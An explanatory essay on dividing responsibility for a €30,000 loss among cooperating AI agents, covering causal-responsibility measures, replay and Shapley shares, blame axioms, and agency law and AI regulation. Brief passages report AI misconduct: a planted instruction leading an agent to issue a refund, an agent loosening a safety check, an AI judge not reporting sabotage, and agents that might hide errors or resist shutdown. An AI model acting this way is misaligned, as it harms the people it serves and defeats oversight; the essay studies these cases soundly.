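Suppose the payment system releases a deposit if either of two agents approves it, and both do. If either agent had refused, the other's approval would still have released the money. Neither approval therefore passes the but-for test, although together they caused the payment.

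### Degrees of responsibility

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern dealt with this problem by giving each agent a degree of responsibility:

degree = 1 / (1 + k)

Here, k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the agent's act. For each approver, k is 1, because the outcome depends on its approval only without the other approval, so its degree of responsibility is 1/2. For the sourcing and payment agents, k is 0, so each has a degree of 1.

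These degrees need not add up to 1, so they are not shares of a loss. If any one of five approvers could release the money, each has a degree of 1/5. If the system needed all five approvals, each would have a degree of 1, and the degrees would add up to 5. A company that multiplied €30,000 by each agent's degree in the laptop order would charge the two agents €60,000 in total.

An agent can also lower its degree of responsibility by retrying failed actions. Suppose the payment agent automatically retries at 10:31 if a payment fails at 10:30. Preventing the loss at the payment stage now means changing two of its acts, the payment and the retry, so its degree falls to 1/2. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) corrects for this by not counting an agent's own hypothetical acts,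 such as the retry, which brings the degree for that cause back to 1. The paper also considers all the causes an agent took part in, while the original definition uses only the one that gives the highest degree.

They add the condition that an act can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined alternative. In the real run, the payment agent made no second payment at 10:31 because the first had gone through. If the first had failed, the agent would have had different information, so its inaction at 10:31 is not part of the cause. In simulated games of Goofspiel, a card game, applying this condition and a related one changed the agents' degrees of responsibility. The maximum total change ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the method.

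### Running the failure again

The degrees assume that an investigator knows what would have happened otherwise. With a language model this is uncertain, because the same model can act differently on the same input. An investigator can estimate it by replay, restoring the agent's situation just before a decision, letting the agent decide again, and continuing the run. Repeating this many times shows how often the bad outcome recurs.

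*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, June 2026) describes a customer-service agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Issuing the refund only carried out the decision made one step earlier, so the decision is the step worth rerunning.

An investigator can use replay to test an omission that left no entry in the log. For example, they can repeatedly restart the sourcing agent from just after it read the coordinator's message at 10:21 and count how often it warns the payment agent.

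However, rerunning an early step also reruns everything after it. The coordinator's message was correct, but if the investigator restarted the laptop order there, the loss would often disappear because the sourcing and payment agents would both decide again. The size of the effect therefore can't identify the cause. Shah instead chooses the latest step at which deciding again still produces a statistically clear improvement in the run's outcome.

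In a test on an artificial three-step model, the rule correctly identified the middle step, which was designed to be decisive. All the reported accuracy tests use such models, where the answer is known in advance. Real chains are harder to replay because models on shared servers can give different answers even at their most predictable setting, and the method does not cover tools with real side effects. Replaying the laptop order would require a simulated payment system, or each run could cost another €30,000.

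*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses replay to test other models' diagnoses. Its October benchmark contains 62 failed runs from a simulated online shop's back office. A diagnosing model reads a run, chooses one step and proposes one replacement action. The software restores the situation before that step, makes the replacement, and lets the original agent continue five times. It also runs five continuations with the original action as a placebo. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

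The placebo matters because agents sometimes recover without help. When the experimenters restarted runs at random steps and changed nothing, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Grok 4.7, the best of 13 models, raised the success rate 51.3 points above the placebo's, but no difference between two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There were five failures that no model fixed.

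Always changing the last step worked poorly. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it could choose any step and 28.1 when it had to choose the last. Naagarajan and Streif found this shortcut very effective against labelled answers, but it is much less useful for repairing a run. A wrong repair can also do harm. In one run, the agent's only recorded error was a missing or incomplete email, and most models fixed it by replacing that email. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund one step earlier, and all five continuations failed, although three of five had succeeded with the original action.

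A successful repair doesn't identify a single cause. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips a policy document at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the refund could repair the run. The benchmark accepts either repair, and each run has only one working agent, so it doesn't help divide a loss between agents.

### Calculating shares of the €30,000

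Suppose the company divides the loss by rerunning both agents' decisions many times. The sourcing agent forwards the change in 80% of runs. When the payment agent hasn't been told of the change, it checks the version 50% of the time. The agents behave independently, and either forwarding the change or checking the version prevents the loss. These rates are invented, but a company could estimate real ones from its reruns.

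| Omissions kept as they happened | Agents that decide again | Chance of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 |
| Sourcing agent's silence | Payment agent | 0.50 |
| Payment agent's missing check | Sourcing agent | 0.20 |
| Both | None | 1 |

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, turns these four figures into shares. It starts with neither omission in place, adds them one at a time, and records how much each one raises the chance of the loss. Because the order affects the result, it averages over all possible orders:

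| Order | Added by the sourcing agent | Added by the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing agent first | 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 | 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 |
| Payment agent first | 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The sourcing agent's share is €18,000 and the payment agent's is €9,000. The remaining €3,000 is background risk, because the loss would still have happened in 10% of runs if both agents had made their decisions again.

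Shah calculates shares the same way. In an artificial case where the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong, the estimated shares were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about zero for an irrelevant third step. The shares summed to 0.909, very close to the exact answer of 0.91.

The last-rescue rule gives a different result for the laptop order. Restarting at the sourcing agent's decision cuts the chance of the loss from 1 to 0.10. Restarting at the payment agent's decision, with the sourcing agent's silence unchanged, cuts it to 0.50. Both effects are clear with enough runs, and the payment agent acted later, so the rule picks the payment agent. The two reductions, 0.90 and 0.50, total more than the 0.90 available, so they can't be used as shares of responsibility either.

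The rule identifies the company's last chance to prevent the loss, which helps it decide where to put a safeguard. The Shapley shares measure how much each omission raised the chance of the loss compared with the agents' usual behaviour. A company could sensibly install a check at the payment agent and still attribute twice as much of the loss to the sourcing agent.

The shares depend on which agents the calculation includes. Suppose the coordinator follows up in time in 40% of reruns, which would also prevent the loss. Counting its failure to follow up changes the shares to €14,800 for the sourcing agent, €7,600 for the payment agent and €5,800 for the coordinator, with €1,800 of background risk. The other two agents' shares are larger in the first calculation because it leaves the coordinator out.

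Two omissions need only four estimates, but a longer run with 20 decisions has more than a million combinations, so software has to estimate the shares from a sample of them. Each estimate is also imprecise if it comes from only a few reruns. If the 80% came from eight successes in ten reruns, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 49% and 94%, which would put the sourcing agent's share between about €11,000 and €21,000.

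### What the agents usually do and what they could have done

A more basic objection is that these shares assign no responsibility to a consistently bad agent. If the sourcing agent never forwarded changes, rerunning its decision would make no difference, and its share would be zero. The payment agent's share would be €15,000, and the other €15,000 would become background risk. A company shouldn't dismiss background risk as bad luck, because it may include the effect of an agent that somebody built or configured badly.

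In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (May 2026) avoid this result by comparing what agents did with the best they could have done. They also use the Shapley value, but when they leave an agent's actual conduct out of the calculation, they assume that the agent does everything possible to prevent the harm.

In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes. The first car would have had a 0.2 probability of failing to stop if it had braked, and the second a 0.6 probability. The chance of a crash is 1 if neither brakes, 0.6 if only the second brakes, 0.2 if only the first brakes, and 0.12 if both do. The first car's responsibility is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24. The first has more because braking was more likely to stop it. The remaining 0.12 belongs to neither car, since that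 risk would have remained even if both had braked.

If forwarding the change and checking the version always work, both agents in the laptop order could have prevented the loss with certainty. This method would then assign €15,000 to each agent and leave no background risk, however often the agents fail.

Comparing agents with their usual behaviour is more useful for predicting what would happen if the company ran the same agents again. Comparing them with their best available behaviour is fairer for judging them, because an agent can't reduce its share of responsibility by being unreliable. But someone has to decide what each agent could have done, and overestimating this can make an agent responsible for failing at something it was never built to do. Mu and Najib don't present their measure as an account of moral responsibility.

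### Why no rule has every desirable property

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, list properties that a rule for dividing blame should have. Four of them conflict:

- Efficiency: the blame adds up to exactly the loss that the agents could have avoided.
- Symmetry: agents that make the same difference receive the same blame.
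- Invariance: an agent that makes no difference receives none.
- Performance monotonicity: an agent's blame doesn't rise when it changes its behaviour in a way that leaves the group at least as well off, while the others carry on as before.

They prove that no rule can have all four. The table applies three of the rules they study to a €30,000 loss, assuming that each agent could have acted perfectly.

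| Rule | Sourcing and payment agents | Two approvers, either of whom could release the money |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution: the loss each agent could have prevented alone | €30,000 each | Nothing |
| Shapley value | €15,000 each | €15,000 each |
| Average participation | €15,000 each | €5,000 each |

Marginal contribution expresses the result of the but-for test in euros and has the same weakness. It charges the first pair twice the loss in total and the second pair nothing. The Shapley value always divides the whole avoidable loss, but it doesn't always reward better behaviour.

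For example, suppose each order carries a 5% chance that the sourcing agent misses a change and the company loses €30,000, an expected loss of €1,500. The payment agent could prevent this loss with a manual check that costs €1,000 per order, saving the company €500 on average. Yet under the Shapley rule, checking raises the payment agent's blame from €250 to €500 per order. This is because the calculation also includes the case where the sourcing agent is perfect and the check wastes money. An agent can therefore receive more blame for adapting sensibly to an unreliable partner.

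Triantafyllou and colleagues designed average participation to reduce this problem. For every group of agents, the method calculates how much the group could have saved and divides that amount equally among the members that make a difference. It then averages over the groups. In the example, the payment agent's blame falls from about €417 to €167 when that agent starts checking. However, the method can leave some of the loss unassigned, as it does with €20,000 in the case of the two approvers. It also satisfies only a weaker form of performance monotonicity, which applies as long as the same agents continue to make a difference.

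The best choice depends on the purpose. A company that has to divide a whole bill needs efficiency. A company that uses blame to train or select agents should care more about performance monotonicity, because otherwise it may teach them not to check each other's work.

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that an agent should not receive more blame just because the investigator doesn't know exactly how the agents behave. They call this "Blackstone consistency", after the jurist William Blackstone's view that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. To satisfy it, the investigator calculates the agent's blame for every plausible pattern of behaviour and uses the lowest figure. On the same principle, a company with only ten reruns would assign the sourcing agent about €11,000 instead of €18,000. This protects agents from guesswork but leaves more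 of the loss unassigned.

### Assigning responsibility while the agents are working

These methods divide a loss after it has happened. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Alqithami, 2025) proposes tracing responsibility during the work and correcting the agents before harm builds up. The system records the agents' interactions, watches for changes in their collective behaviour, estimates which agents are most responsible, and changes those agents' rewards or adjusts how they choose actions. The evidence comes only from simulations, with up to 100 agents in this version.

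An extended version, *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025), reports 87,480 simulated runs with learning agents in two tasks, sharing a resource and contributing to a public good. In 96% of the settings tested, the system reduced the share of interactions that broke the rules, and the median reduction was 11.9%. In one resource-sharing test with 50 agents, the share fell from 75.4% to 62.6%, so most interactions still broke the rules.

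When the experimenters removed the attribution step, the system could no longer identify which agents to adjust, and the share went back to 75.4%. When 10% of the agents were set up to misbehave, the agent ranked most responsible was one of them in 97% of the runs that produced a ranking.

An idealised guard that stopped every forbidden action did much better, reducing violations to zero and leaving the group better off. It doesn't identify who tried to break a rule, but for the laptop deposit, preventing the violation matters more. The simulated system also took a median of 71 steps to detect deliberate misbehaviour, which would be far too late for a single payment.

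The rules in these simulations stay fixed after the agents start work. If a manager changed the goal, agents that correctly switched from 200 laptops to 120 might appear to have started misbehaving. The system would need each new version of the goal before it could evaluate them, as does the source check in the section on permissions.

### Judging an act by the right goal version

To decide whether an agent did anything wrong, an investigator needs a standard of conduct, because the calculations so far don't settle that question. When the goal has changed, the fairest standard is the version of the goal that the agent had or should have had when it acted. An agent "had" a version if it had received that version in readable form. It "should have had" a version if it would have received that version by carrying out its duties, such as reading its messages or checking the order before paying.

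| Act | Version the agent had | Version it should have had | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment at 10:15 | 1 | 1 | No fault |
| Sourcing agent's silence from 10:21, with a duty to warn within two minutes | 2 | 2 | At fault from 10:23 |
| Payment at 10:30, with no duty to check | 1 | 1 | No fault |
| Payment at 10:30, with a duty to check | 1 | 2 | At fault |

This standard takes the "latest version received" standard, which is used to identify the first wrong step, and adds the duty to find out. Without that duty, the payment agent could skip a required check and then defend the payment by pointing to version 1.

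Existing work on causation offers some support. Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame, and Triantafyllou and colleagues note that the degree of blame in Chockler and Halpern's account depends on what the agent believes about the situation. Requiring an agent to have the same information in the imagined alternative also ties its acts to what it knew. But neither idea was designed for changing goals, and a standard based only on belief would excuse an agent that never read its messages.

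The simplest alternative is to judge every act by the version in force, because the investigator only has to compare two version numbers. This also gives the payment agent's owner a reason to add a version check even if no contract requires one. Under the more lenient standard, the owner might prefer to keep the agent uninformed. That is a serious objection to the lenient standard, and the duty to find out only partly resolves it, because an owner can still try to keep that duty out of the hand-off.

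A default rule would help. Unless the hand-off says otherwise, an agent should check the goal version before any irreversible act if a check is available and costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent. If a check costs €1 and the deposit is €30,000, the check is worthwhile if the chance of a missed change exceeds 1 in 30,000. Under this default, the payment agent in the original laptop order would be at fault if it could have looked up the order, but not otherwise.

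It may also be unclear which duties an agent had, especially once investigators know about the loss and every missed precaution looks obvious. The company can reduce this uncertainty by writing the duties down before work begins. If it didn't, investigators should ask what a careful agent in that role would have done with the information available at the time. They may still disagree. Expert reviewers in an experiment by In and colleagues applied different expectations to the same run.

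An agent also should not be excused because it misunderstood a message it received. In IntentFlux, models often gave an answer based on the old requirement even though they had been given the revised one. Under the proposed standard, such an agent counts as having the new version. If the message was ambiguous, part of the fault may lie with whoever wrote it.

### Causing a loss without being to blame

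An agent's causal share and its blame can differ widely. Under the original hand-off, the payment agent has no duty to check and no access to the order record, so it has no blame despite its causal share of €9,000. The sourcing agent's causal share is €18,000, and it is to blame only if its job included recalling the payment. Even if it is the only agent at fault, its causal share stays at €18,000 rather than rising to €27,000.

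The manager also passes the but-for test, since the deposit would not have been wasted if the order had never changed. But the manager was entitled to change it and told the coordinator immediately. Whoever calculates the shares must decide whether to include the manager, and that decision already reflects a view about whose conduct is open to question. A company trying to prevent similar losses might include the manager, because asking managers to confirm their orders before 10:00 could be the easiest remedy, but it would have no reason to if it wanted to know who did wrong.

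An agent can also be to blame without causing any loss. If the sourcing agent stays silent and the payment agent happens to check the version, the company keeps its €30,000. There is no loss to divide, but the sourcing agent has still breached the same duty. Because the payment agent checks in 50% of runs, a company that examined only losses would miss half of these breaches. The company should count all of them when it decides whether to keep using the sourcing agent.

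If the payment goes out at 10:22, before the sourcing agent's time limit expires, and the payment agent has no duty to check, both agents would have a causal share but neither would be to blame. The contract or the law would then have to assign the cost on some basis other than blame.

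## Which person or organisation answers for the outcome

A court can't order software to repay the lost deposit, even if an agent was to blame. The company can be compensated for the sourcing agent's €18,000 causal share and the payment agent's €9,000 share only if some person or firm owed it a duty.

Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares for bereaved travellers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

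A payment agent's causal share can't simply pass to the agent's owner, because one firm may have trained its language model, another may have built the agent, and a third may run it. The share could be €9,000 whether the model failed to follow an instruction to check the goal version or nobody wrote one. In the first case, investigators would look at the model and at the firm that chose it for payments. In the second, they would look at whoever designed the hand-off.

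### Consequences that never reach the agent

DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that accountability can't steer an agent that bears no consequences. A scientist who loosens a safety check to make a simulation finish knows that doing so could damage their career. An agent assigned to rescue the same simulation could also loosen the check. Engineers might then retrain, restrict or shut down the agent, but it had no career to protect when it made the choice.

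An agent whose developers rewarded it for finishing jobs may correctly predict that the change will hide a fault and still make the change, so better foresight doesn't solve this problem.

The best reply is that we hold firms responsible for the autopilots and medical devices they make and use, without expecting the devices to fear punishment, and those firms have good reason to make them safe. DeBardeleben accepts much of this, but answers that liability mainly matters after a failure unless the firm turns it into controls that work before the agent acts, such as narrow permissions and independent approval. The process that proposes an action should not be its only reviewer. But adding a second model may not be enough. He cites simulations by Anthropic in which an AI judge declined to report an agent's sabotage because it shared the agent's objection to the work.

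When a firm expects to pay for its agents' mistakes, the reply seems stronger than DeBardeleben allows. A payment firm that would owe €30,000 has a reason to install a €1 version check before its first payment, so liability can influence the agent's design before anything goes wrong. Liability has much less influence if the firm expects to avoid paying, for example because nobody can trace the payment, the firm has no money, or its contract limits what it owes.

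Developers could try to give agents something to lose, such as a lasting interest in staying in operation. DeBardeleben considers this possible but risky, because such an agent might hide its mistakes or resist shutdown. A payment agent with such an interest would have a reason to conceal the outdated payment from investigators.

### Many hands, responsibility gaps and crumple zones

Even if firms and people can answer for software, it may be hard to say which of them should. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called one version of this the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is difficult to identify anyone responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computer systems in 1996. In the laptop order, one employee may have written the coordinator's instructions, another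 may have chosen the payment agent, and a third may have decided that a version record wasn't worth the money, but none of them intended to waste a deposit.

Thompson objected to the conclusion that nobody is responsible. A person's responsibility doesn't shrink just because other people also contributed. If a payment needs five approvers, for example, each can be fully responsible for it. In the laptop order, many hands are also a practical problem, which the company could have avoided by assigning one named employee to approve the hand-offs.

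In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people are normally responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. A machine that learns after leaving the factory may act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. It may then be unfair to blame either of them, and the machine can't take the blame itself.

Critics reply that people can be responsible for using a machine they know to be unpredictable. Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) and argues that our ordinary ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough for such cases. The attack on Hugging Face supports the critics. DeBardeleben reports that the company reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days, and no person directed them individually. But OpenAI had instructed the system to pursue advanced exploitation,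 reduced its refusals of cyber requests, and relied on containment that failed. Investigators can ask people to explain all three decisions.

If a careful firm tests an agent thoroughly and the agent then causes a kind of harm that no one had reason to expect, it is hard to find anyone who deserves blame. The law can still make the firm pay for the harm, but that doesn't show that anyone did wrong.

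Blame can also fall on someone who had little control, as in the moral crumple zones mentioned earlier. Madeleine Clare Elish, who introduced the term, includes among her cases Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly an aircraft that automation normally controlled.

The objection to calling human operators crumple zones is that they are sometimes at fault too. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. US accident investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety management. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The crumple zone idea explains why it was unfair for her to answer alone, but she was still partly at fault.

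A reasonable test is whether the person had the information, time and authority to stop the harm. By that test, a manager who receives a complete request and approves the deposit without reading it deserves much more of the blame than one who saw only the amount.

### Does delegating a decision shift the punishment?

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested whether people can escape punishment by letting someone else decide. Students in Zurich played in groups of four for points worth real money. The first player could divide 20 points fairly, with five for everyone, or unfairly, with nine each for the first two players and one each for the other two. The first player could also pass the decision to the second, who then had to choose.

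The software then picked one of the two receivers, who could give up a point to take away up to seven points from the others. Both receivers had already stated what they would do in every situation. The table shows the average punishment when the outcome was unfair.

| How the unfair outcome came about | Points taken from the first player | Points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The first player chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
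| The first player delegated, and the second player chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The first player delegated to a die, which produced it | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| The first player could only be fair or delegate, and the second player chose it | 1.53 | 2.85 |

Delegating to another person reduced the first player's punishment by about 69%. The players seem to have expected this, because 56% delegated when the receivers could punish them and only 17% when nobody could. Delegating also earned the first player the most on average, at 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing fairly and 4.73 for choosing unfairly. In a repeated version of the game, the receivers did not learn to punish delegators more over ten rounds.

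Bartling and Fischbacher also propose measuring responsibility by how much each player's move raised the chance of the unfair outcome. Based on the players' actual choices, this chance was 39% before anyone moved, 40% after the first player delegated, and 100% after the second player chose the unfair outcome. By this measure, the first player bears about 2% of the responsibility and the second about 98%. The receivers were harsher on delegators than the measure implies, giving them about 25% of the punishment that fell on the two players.

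Like causal shares based on agents' usual behaviour, the measure would assign no responsibility to a second player whom everyone expected to be unfair.

It is unclear whether people would treat software more like the second player or the die. The die may be the closer comparison, because the second player chose freely and gained from being unfair, while a payment agent gains nothing from wasting a deposit. Players who used the die received 36% less punishment than those in the same version of the game who chose the unfair division themselves. If people treat software like the die, a firm could still escape some blame by delegating to it, but less than by delegating to a person.

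Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues measured cheating, not punishment, in their study of AI delegates, *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). People asked for more cheating when they could give a machine a broad goal instead of exact instructions. Machines were also far more likely than human delegates to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Delegating to software could therefore increase a firm's misconduct while reducing the blame it receives, although neither experiment tested the two effects together.

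### Agents, subagents and changed instructions in law

In law, an agent is a person or firm that acts for someone else. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US law that courts often follow, treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. The laptop order involves three software agents, but if the manager's company runs them all, the only agents in the legal sense are the company's own staff.

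The rules on subagents matter when outside firms join the chain. Suppose the company hires a procurement firm to run the sourcing agent, and the procurement firm hires a payment firm. The payment firm is then a subagent. The procurement firm needs authority to appoint it and is responsible to the company for the payment firm's conduct. Tomašev and colleagues have a similar rule that an agent can't excuse itself by blaming a subcontractor.

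When a principal withdraws an instruction, the agent's authority ends once the agent has notice of the change. Under the Restatement, a firm has notice of anything it knows, has reason to know, or should know to fulfil its duties. This rule is similar to judging an agent by the goal version it had or should have had. Under the rule, the payment firm had notice of version 2 at 10:30 only if it had a duty to check the order.

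What an agent learns in its work usually counts as known to its principal, but what the principal knows doesn't generally count as known to the agent. So the fact that the procurement firm knew about version 2 at 10:21 doesn't mean that the payment firm did.

The supplier can rely on an agent's apparent authority until it has reason to doubt that authority, so the company can't demand the deposit back just because the manager had changed the order ten minutes earlier. A company that pays in euros would probably be subject to a European country's law, whose rules may differ in detail.

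### The EU AI Act on logs, deployers and new providers

The EU AI Act places most of its duties on two kinds of organisation, providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for non-personal activity. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants.

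Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text as amended in July. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor how the system is working. The article lists specific entries, such as the start and end of each use, only for certain biometric systems. It does not mention goal versions or hand-offs, so a company could keep the required logs and still be unable to show which version of the goal an agent acted on.

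Article 26 contains the deployer's duties:

- Use the system according to its instructions.
- Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- Monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the provider or distributor and the authorities if it may present a risk.
- Report serious incidents immediately, starting with the provider.
- Keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

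The oversight rule offers some protection against moral crumple zones, because a deployer can't comply by appointing someone who has no power to intervene.

Under Article 25, a deployer or another firm takes on the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider is then no longer the system's provider, but it must still share documentation, known limitations and technical access with the new provider, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should make the system high-risk.

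The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones these articles to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. It also adds fines for original providers that refuse the required help. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

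### A new task or a new purpose

The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Changing one order does not change that purpose. If the provider sells the sourcing agent for buying office equipment, buying 120 laptops falls within the intended purpose as clearly as buying 200 does.

| | Change of a task's goal | Change of a system's intended purpose |
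|---|---|---|
| Example | Buy 120 laptops instead of 200 | Rank job applicants instead of buying equipment |
| Where to find the original | The order | The provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation |
| Who can make the change | Someone entitled to change the order | Any firm that puts the system to a different use |
| Possible legal effect | The authority to carry out the old order ends once the agent has notice | The firm may take on the provider's duties |

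A single message can both add a task and request a use that the Act classes as high-risk. For example, the manager might write to the sourcing agent, "When you've finished, rank these job applicants too." Article 25 doesn't specify whether one such task is enough to change a system's intended purpose. To avoid this uncertainty, the company could have the software that records goal versions flag any request for a listed high-risk use, so that a person reviews it before the agent starts.

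### Product liability, California and Singapore

The AI Act sets rules for how firms build and use AI, and authorities can fine firms that break them. The Act doesn't determine how much a firm owes someone who suffers a loss, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive does for some kinds of harm. It applies to products, including software, that firms place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a manufacturer may have to pay compensation for harm caused by a defect even if it wasn't negligent.

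Only individuals can claim under the directive, so it would not help the laptop company. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses or property used only for work. It might help a pedestrian injured by a delivery robot that followed outdated instructions, and the manufacturer couldn't exclude that liability by contract.

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant that developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* gives the effective date as 1 January 2026. The law firm Baker Botts says the law follows from an idea that IBM expressed in 1979, that computers can't be accountable.

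The bill doesn't make every developer or user liable, because defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or organisations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had warned in *AB 316* (2025), its analysis of the bill, that autonomous systems can behave in ways their developers and deployers can't foresee, which makes it harder for courts to apply traditional rules. Much of that difficulty remains, because the final law still lets defendants dispute foreseeability. For example, a payment firm could not argue that its agent made its own decision, but it could still argue that nobody told the firm the order had changed.

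Singapore's guidance is voluntary. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit risks before they deploy agents, keep people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls and help users act responsibly. It recommends human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. Ignoring the advice would not in itself break the law, but a customer could make it binding on a firm by contract.

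| Rules | Position in December 2026 | Effect on the €30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 25 and 26 | Not yet applicable | None, because buying laptops is not a listed high-risk use |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December | None, because the loss is a company's and purely financial |
| California's AB 316 | In force since 1 January | If California law applies, a defendant can't blame the software's autonomy |
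| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Voluntary | None, unless a contract adopts it |

### Who bears the €30,000

Since none of these rules decides the case, the result depends mainly on ordinary contract and agency law. The table shows each result under principles like those in the Restatement, and how one extra contract term could change it.

| Who runs the agents | Who bears the loss by default | Extra contract term | New result |
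|---|---|---|---|
| The manager's company runs all three | The company | The supplier refunds deposits on orders cancelled the same day | The company gets its €30,000 back if it cancels in time |
| A payment firm runs the payment agent and receives no notice | The company | The firm must check the goal version before any non-refundable payment | The firm may owe up to €30,000 |
| A payment firm runs the payment agent and receives notice at 10:25 | The payment firm | The firm has ten minutes to act on a notice | The company |
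| A procurement firm runs the sourcing agent and hires the payment firm | Probably the procurement firm | The company bears payments made within 15 minutes of a change | The company |

If the manager's company runs all three agents, it bears both causal shares and the €3,000 of background risk. The company may use the shares to decide which agent to repair or which department's budget to charge, but they don't create a claim against anyone. Someone in the company must still answer for the outcome, and the best candidate is the person who approved hand-offs without requiring agents to pass on changes.

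The company might have a claim against the sourcing agent's developer if the developer had promised that its software would forward changes within two minutes. A general promise that the software "supports purchasing" would be much harder to rely on.

If another firm runs the payment agent, the company still bears the whole loss under the original hand-off. The payment agent has a causal share of €9,000, but the firm behind it had no notice of version 2 and no duty to look for it. If the company sued in California, AB 316 would prevent the payment firm from using its agent's autonomy as a defence, but the firm wouldn't need that defence.

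If the payment firm had a duty to check the version, the company would have a claim, though perhaps not for the full amount. The firm could point out that the company's own agent had stayed silent for nine minutes, and some legal systems reduce compensation when the claimant contributed to the loss. If a court followed the two-to-one ratio of the causal shares, the firm would pay €10,000 and the company would bear €20,000. But the court wouldn't have to use that ratio, and might put more weight on the firm's failure to do a check it had expressly promised.

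Limits on liability can matter more than any of these arguments. If the contract caps the firm's liability at €500, the company recovers at most that amount, even if the firm was entirely at fault. The cap also weakens the firm's incentive to install the check, which makes DeBardeleben's worry about relying on liability more convincing. A company that accepts a low cap should therefore keep the final release of the payment in its own system.

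When a procurement firm runs the sourcing agent, the firm itself failed to forward the change after 10:21. It probably had a duty to take reasonable care to do so, even without an express two-minute limit. A clause excluding liability for subcontractors would not clearly protect it, because the payment firm did nothing wrong. The extra term in the table would protect it, because that term puts the risk of a recent change on the company regardless of fault.

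A term of this kind can also determine who bears the loss from the 10:22 payment, for which neither agent is to blame. Without one, the company would normally bear it. A payment firm might agree to take the risk for a fee. If one payment in 1,000 went out between a change and its notice, the expected loss on a €30,000 deposit would be €30, so the firm would have to charge at least €30 per payment. A €1 version check would be cheaper if it caught nearly all of these cases.
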